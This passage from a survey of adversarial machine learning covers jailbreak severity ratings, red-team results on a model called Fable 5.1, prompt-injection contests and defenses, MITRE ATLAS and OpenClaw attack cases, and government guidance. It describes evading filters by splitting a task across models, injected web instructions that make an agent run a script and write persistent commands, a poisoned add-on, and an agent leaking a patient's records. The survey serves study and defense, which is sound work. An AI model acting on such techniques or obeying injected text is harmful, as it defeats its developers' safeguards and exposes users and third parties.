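The repair was quick, but the new classifier also flagged more innocent requests during routine coding. The biology filters had been too strict as well. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update led the system to pass about 85 percent fewer biology questions to a weaker model.

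The episode showed that companies and governments had no common way to judge a jailbreak's seriousness. Anthropic began drafting a scale from 0 to 4 with several other companies. A jailbreak gets a higher rating if it gives attackers abilities they lack, works for many tasks, takes little skill to use and is easy to find. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets a 0.

Rating jailbreaks on a scale is more informative than asking only whether they are universal. *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an attacker may not need a universal jailbreak and could switch to another narrow one whenever the first stops working. A scale that rates each jailbreak separately could miss that danger too, although Anthropic's draft allows a higher rating for jailbreaks that are worse in combination.

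The next version, Fable 5.1, came out in September. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to make the model reproduce attacks on known software flaws. The testers never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions they got one by asking Fable 5.1 for pieces of work that each looked legitimate and having a weaker model supply the critical part. Requests that stated the real goal were blocked.

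Anthropic expected that weaker models could have produced comparable results on their own. If so, the help from Fable 5.1 made little difference, but testing the weaker model alone would provide better evidence. The sessions also suggest that filters that check one conversation at a time can miss an attacker's task when it is spread over several conversations or several companies' models.

### Agents that read untrusted text

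Filters for dangerous knowledge do little to stop prompt injection, because the injected request may be ordinary. Nasr and colleagues tested ten of the twelve defenses against injections, so the poor results apply especially to agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes another large public contest, in which people competed for money to make agents break their rules. In one example, an assistant looked up and disclosed another patient's medical records. The organizers added successful attacks to public benchmarks, which help developers find weaknesses but become weaker tests once developers can prepare for them.

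Newer models seem to resist injection better. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, had the best result so far on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an external test of indirect prompt injection. These results compare models, but a user also needs to know how much risk remains. If each injection had a 1 percent chance of working, an agent that met 100 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of obeying at least one.

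In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues also proposed a design that limits what an agent can do after it reads untrusted text. One model writes a plan after seeing only the user's request. A second model reads emails and web pages but cannot use tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan and checks where each piece of information came from. An instruction hidden in an email therefore cannot add a step to the plan, though it can still corrupt the second model's summary.

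This design resembles the separation of commands and data that protects databases from SQL injection, and it doesn't depend on a model recognizing every attack. However, it makes the agent less flexible. If a user says "do whatever my manager's email asks", the agent cannot make a complete plan before reading the email. An attacker may also be able to corrupt information that the plan legitimately uses, such as the amount on an invoice. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defenses, but none was of this kind, so their results provide little evidence about how well it works.

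### Whether there has been progress

Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that the field has moved on to harder problems before solving the simple ones. They say attacks on language models are harder to define, defend against and evaluate than small changes to images. A general-purpose chatbot has no single task to secure, whereas an image classifier has one task and a correct label for each picture.

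The complaint about evaluation is the best supported. Participants in Anthropic's first test earned points by fooling the grader, and in the public challenge the grader refused to assess about 1 percent of submissions. Nasr and colleagues also found automatic graders unreliable and checked their successful attacks by hand.

There has been some progress, if progress includes making attacks harder. The institute's expert needed hours where minutes had once been enough, and Anthropic made its filters efficient enough to run on all traffic. Neither result meets the usual standard for image defenses, under which one reliable attack is enough to call a defense broken. By that standard, the defenses of chat models have failed about as consistently as those of image classifiers did.

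That standard suits a fixed defense in a published paper better than a service that its owner can monitor and update. A company can ban accounts that repeatedly trigger its filters and retrain a classifier within weeks, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Spam filter owners relied on the same advantage. It helps only if the owner learns of an attack in time, and developers of open-weight models lack it because they cannot update copies that people have already downloaded.

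## Industry practice and government guidance, 2019 to 2026

By 2020 researchers had studied attacks on learning systems for more than fifteen years, but few organizations that used such systems were protecting them. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports Microsoft's interviews with developers and security staff at 28 organizations with fairly mature machine learning projects. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, which Microsoft later repeated.) Only 5 of the 28 had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only 6 were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst said attacks on models looked "futuristic" and was more worried about phishing and malware.

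Industry as a whole was probably even less prepared than the 28 organizations, because 22 of them worked in security-sensitive fields and 10 of those were cybersecurity companies.

Kumar and colleagues also asked which attack would hurt each organization most. Poisoning got 10 votes, model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model, got 6, and adversarial examples, the subject of much research, got 2. The researchers thought Tay's notoriety might explain the fear of poisoning. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine learning libraries from companies like Google and Facebook already resisted such attacks, and some customers of cloud services expected the provider to deal with them.

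Kumar and colleagues wanted to copy what had worked for ordinary software. After the Code Red worm of 2001, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix known flaws, then made security checks part of its normal development process. For machine learning, the researchers proposed a public catalog of attacks, automated tests, independent red teams, and a register of vulnerabilities with severity scores.

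### A catalog of attacks

In October 2020, Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organizations released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalog of attacks on machine learning systems. It used the same format as ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of the ways intruders break into computer networks, which groups intruders' methods ("techniques") under the goals they serve ("tactics"). Microsoft explained in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) that security analysts, who already used ATT&CK, would not have to learn a new framework.

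MITRE expanded the matrix into ATLAS in 2021. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, ATLAS takes 14 of its 16 tactics from ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access (gaining a way to use or inspect the model) and AI Attack Staging (preparing an attack on it).

One of the cases in ATLAS is an exercise in which Microsoft's own red team set out to disrupt an internal service of Azure, its cloud business. Prompt Risk DB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* reproduces the steps:

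| Tactic | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathered information about the model |
| Initial Access | Entered the network with a valid account |
| Collection | Found the model file and its training data |
| Exfiltration | Copied both out by ordinary means |
| AI Attack Staging | Used the stolen model to compute adversarial examples offline |
| AI Model Access | Reached the live model through an exposed interface |
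| AI Attack Staging | Checked that the examples fooled the live model |
| Impact | Sent the examples again to carry out the attack |

The first four steps are an ordinary intrusion, and they gave the team the full knowledge that a white-box attack requires. Tighter control of accounts and files might have stopped the team before it computed any gradients. CyberDefenders describes what seems to be the same exercise, but says the team rebuilt the model from its responses to queries. The difference matters to defenders because limiting queries would make rebuilding the model harder but would not protect a model file.

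When MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website, the catalog had 47 techniques and sub-techniques and 13 case studies. According to EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, those totals had grown to 178 and 68 by October 2026. Many of the recent additions concern language models and agents. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits 16 companies, including several large banks, with helping to expand the catalog, which MITRE now updates every month.

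MITRE has also begun to publish quick reports on new threats. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) analyzed four ways to attack OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks on its user's computer. In one, a web page contained hidden instructions that made the agent run a script. The script added lasting instructions to the agent's future prompts, so an attacker could keep sending the agent commands. In another, researchers uploaded a poisoned add-on to a public registry and exploited flaws in the registry to make the add-on look trustworthy. It was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour.

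MITRE identified seven new techniques in these attacks and could not yet recommend mitigations for several techniques in its analysis. It calls the four cases incidents, but researchers discovered or demonstrated all of them, so they are evidence of what attackers could do to OpenClaw rather than of what criminals had done.

Better records of real attacks would help settle such questions. In 2019 the research firm Gartner predicted that, through 2022, 30 percent of cyberattacks on AI would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. Nobody had a reliable count of attacks to check the prediction against. In September 2024, MITRE opened a website where organizations can share anonymized incident reports (MITRE, *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI*, 2024). This may persuade some victims to report attacks they would otherwise hide.

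### Red teams, tools and bounties

Kumar and colleagues credited Facebook with the first AI red team in industry. Microsoft, Google and other large companies have since described their own teams. In January 2025, Microsoft's team published its lessons from testing more than 100 generative AI products. It found that simple attacks often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and concluded that the work of securing an AI system is never finished.

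Smaller organizations can use free tools. CleverHans, SecML and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox run published attacks against classifiers, while Garak and PyRIT send attack prompts to language models and score the answers. A company can repeat these tests whenever it changes a model to help catch old weaknesses that have returned. A good score is weaker evidence of protection against new attacks, since many of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had done well on fixed collections of prompts.

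Companies were slower to pay outsiders for attacks on models than for ordinary software bugs. When OpenAI started a bug bounty in April 2023, it excluded jailbreaks, saying they were not separate bugs it could fix one at a time. Google extended its bounty to some attacks on generative AI that October, but also excluded most jailbreaks. Later bounties, such as Anthropic's, avoided this problem by paying only for a universal jailbreak on a narrow set of dangerous topics. This gives testers a clear target, but no reward for finding weaknesses outside those topics.

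Developers who build products on language models often start with a list of risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes advice on software security. Prompt injection ranked first in OWASP's Top 10 for large language model applications when it was first released in August 2023, and again in the 2025 edition. The list also covers ordinary engineering mistakes, such as giving a model more permissions than it needs. In December 2025 OWASP published a separate list for agents, headed by attacks that change an agent's goal. Contributors choose and rank the risks largely by judgment, so a high rank does not show that an attack is common.

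### Official advice

NIST published a draft terminology in October 2019, written with researchers from MITRE, that divided the subject into attacks, defenses and consequences. The finished taxonomy appeared in January 2024, after the release of ChatGPT. In it, Vassilev and colleagues treated predictive AI, such as classifiers, separately from generative AI. They kept the Berkeley group's three kinds of violation and added a fourth, abuse, for generative systems.

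The March 2025 edition replaced "abuse" with "misuse", which covers attempts to get around the limits a system's owner set. It also gave attacks identification numbers, expanded its coverage of supply chains, and added a section on agents. Two of its six authors came from the British and American government institutes for AI safety and security.

Vassilev and colleagues say that no available defense fully protects against indirect prompt injection, and suggest designing systems on the assumption that such attacks will happen. They also cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of behaving in some unwanted way, there are prompts that will trigger the behavior. Training that makes the behavior rarer without eliminating it therefore leaves the model open to attack. The result does not show that an attacker can find such a prompt easily.

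In November 2023, security agencies from 18 countries, led by Britain and the United States, issued joint guidelines for secure AI development. The guidelines cover a system's design, development, deployment and operation. The agencies advised companies to release a model only after a security evaluation such as red-teaming, and said that suppliers of AI components should take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain. Kumar and colleagues had found that many organizations were relying on suppliers who had not promised to do so.

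Britain followed with a voluntary code of practice in January 2025, and the European standards body ETSI turned it into a technical specification that April. Guidance on agents is less settled. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute reported testing prompt injection on an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time, and the best attack devised for the test succeeded 81 percent. A year later, NIST was still asking the public how developers should secure agents and measure their security.

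None of these documents is binding. Vassilev and colleagues state that theirs creates no legal standard or requirement, and a company can ignore the joint guidelines without breaking the law.

### Duties under European law

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The high-risk category does not include ordinary spam filters, the field's first subject. Where appropriate, developers of high-risk systems must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

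The article does not set a perturbation budget or a maximum attack success rate. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the technical detail. A company that follows their official standards will be legally presumed to comply with the requirements those standards cover. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps updated, reports that as of October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

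A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties, partly because the standards were missing. Article 15 was due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026. It will now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems used for listed purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, to those built into regulated products.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the amendment bought time but did not fix the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems. Robustness is a further difficulty because nobody knows how to build an image classifier that withstands every small change, let alone every realistic attack. A workable standard will therefore probably have to specify which tests and precautions a developer must use, rather than require complete resistance to attack.

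Since August 2, 2025, Article 55 has also required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents. Enforcement began a year later. The law does not specify how well the models must do in the tests. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply, but doing so does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that following an official standard would.

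### What testing and shared records can achieve

Critics object that a test can find a weakness but cannot show that there are no others. Suppose a red team tries 3,000 attacks, drawn at random from some large collection, and all of them fail. If one attack in 1,000 from that collection worked, the chance of this result would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The team can therefore be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. But the calculation covers only attacks from that collection, and a real attacker can invent a new kind. Likewise, a company can check every entry in a catalog like ATLAS and still miss an attack that nobody has recorded.

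Vassilev and colleagues accept much of this criticism but still recommend testing before release. Testing can close off many routes of attack, and may make an attack require more resources than most attackers have. Organizations that build dangerous capabilities or trust models with important decisions may need other safeguards too. This seems right, especially for agents, because their owners can limit the damage by restricting what the agents are allowed to do.

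The case for shared terms and records rests mainly on experience with other software. Kumar and colleagues report that after Microsoft reformed its development process, the number of reported vulnerabilities fell by 45 percent from Windows XP to Windows Vista, and by 91 percent between two versions of its database software. Other differences between the products may explain part of the decline. No similar figure exists for machine learning, so it is unclear how much ATLAS or NIST's taxonomy has reduced successful attacks. The consultancy Thoughtworks, in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), reports from its own experience that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a checkbox exercise. A shared vocabulary could plausibly help with this, although teams can also treat a catalog of attacks as a checklist.

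Evidence about adoption is also thin. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites a study by Boenisch and colleagues, who interviewed 72 practitioners and found little awareness of security and privacy threats, because employers put functionality first. Of the 600 breached organizations in IBM's 2025 report on data breaches, 13 percent reported a breach involving their AI models or applications, and 97 percent of those had lacked proper access controls on their AI systems. Many organizations evidently still lacked ordinary precautions, which might have stopped Microsoft's red team at its second step.
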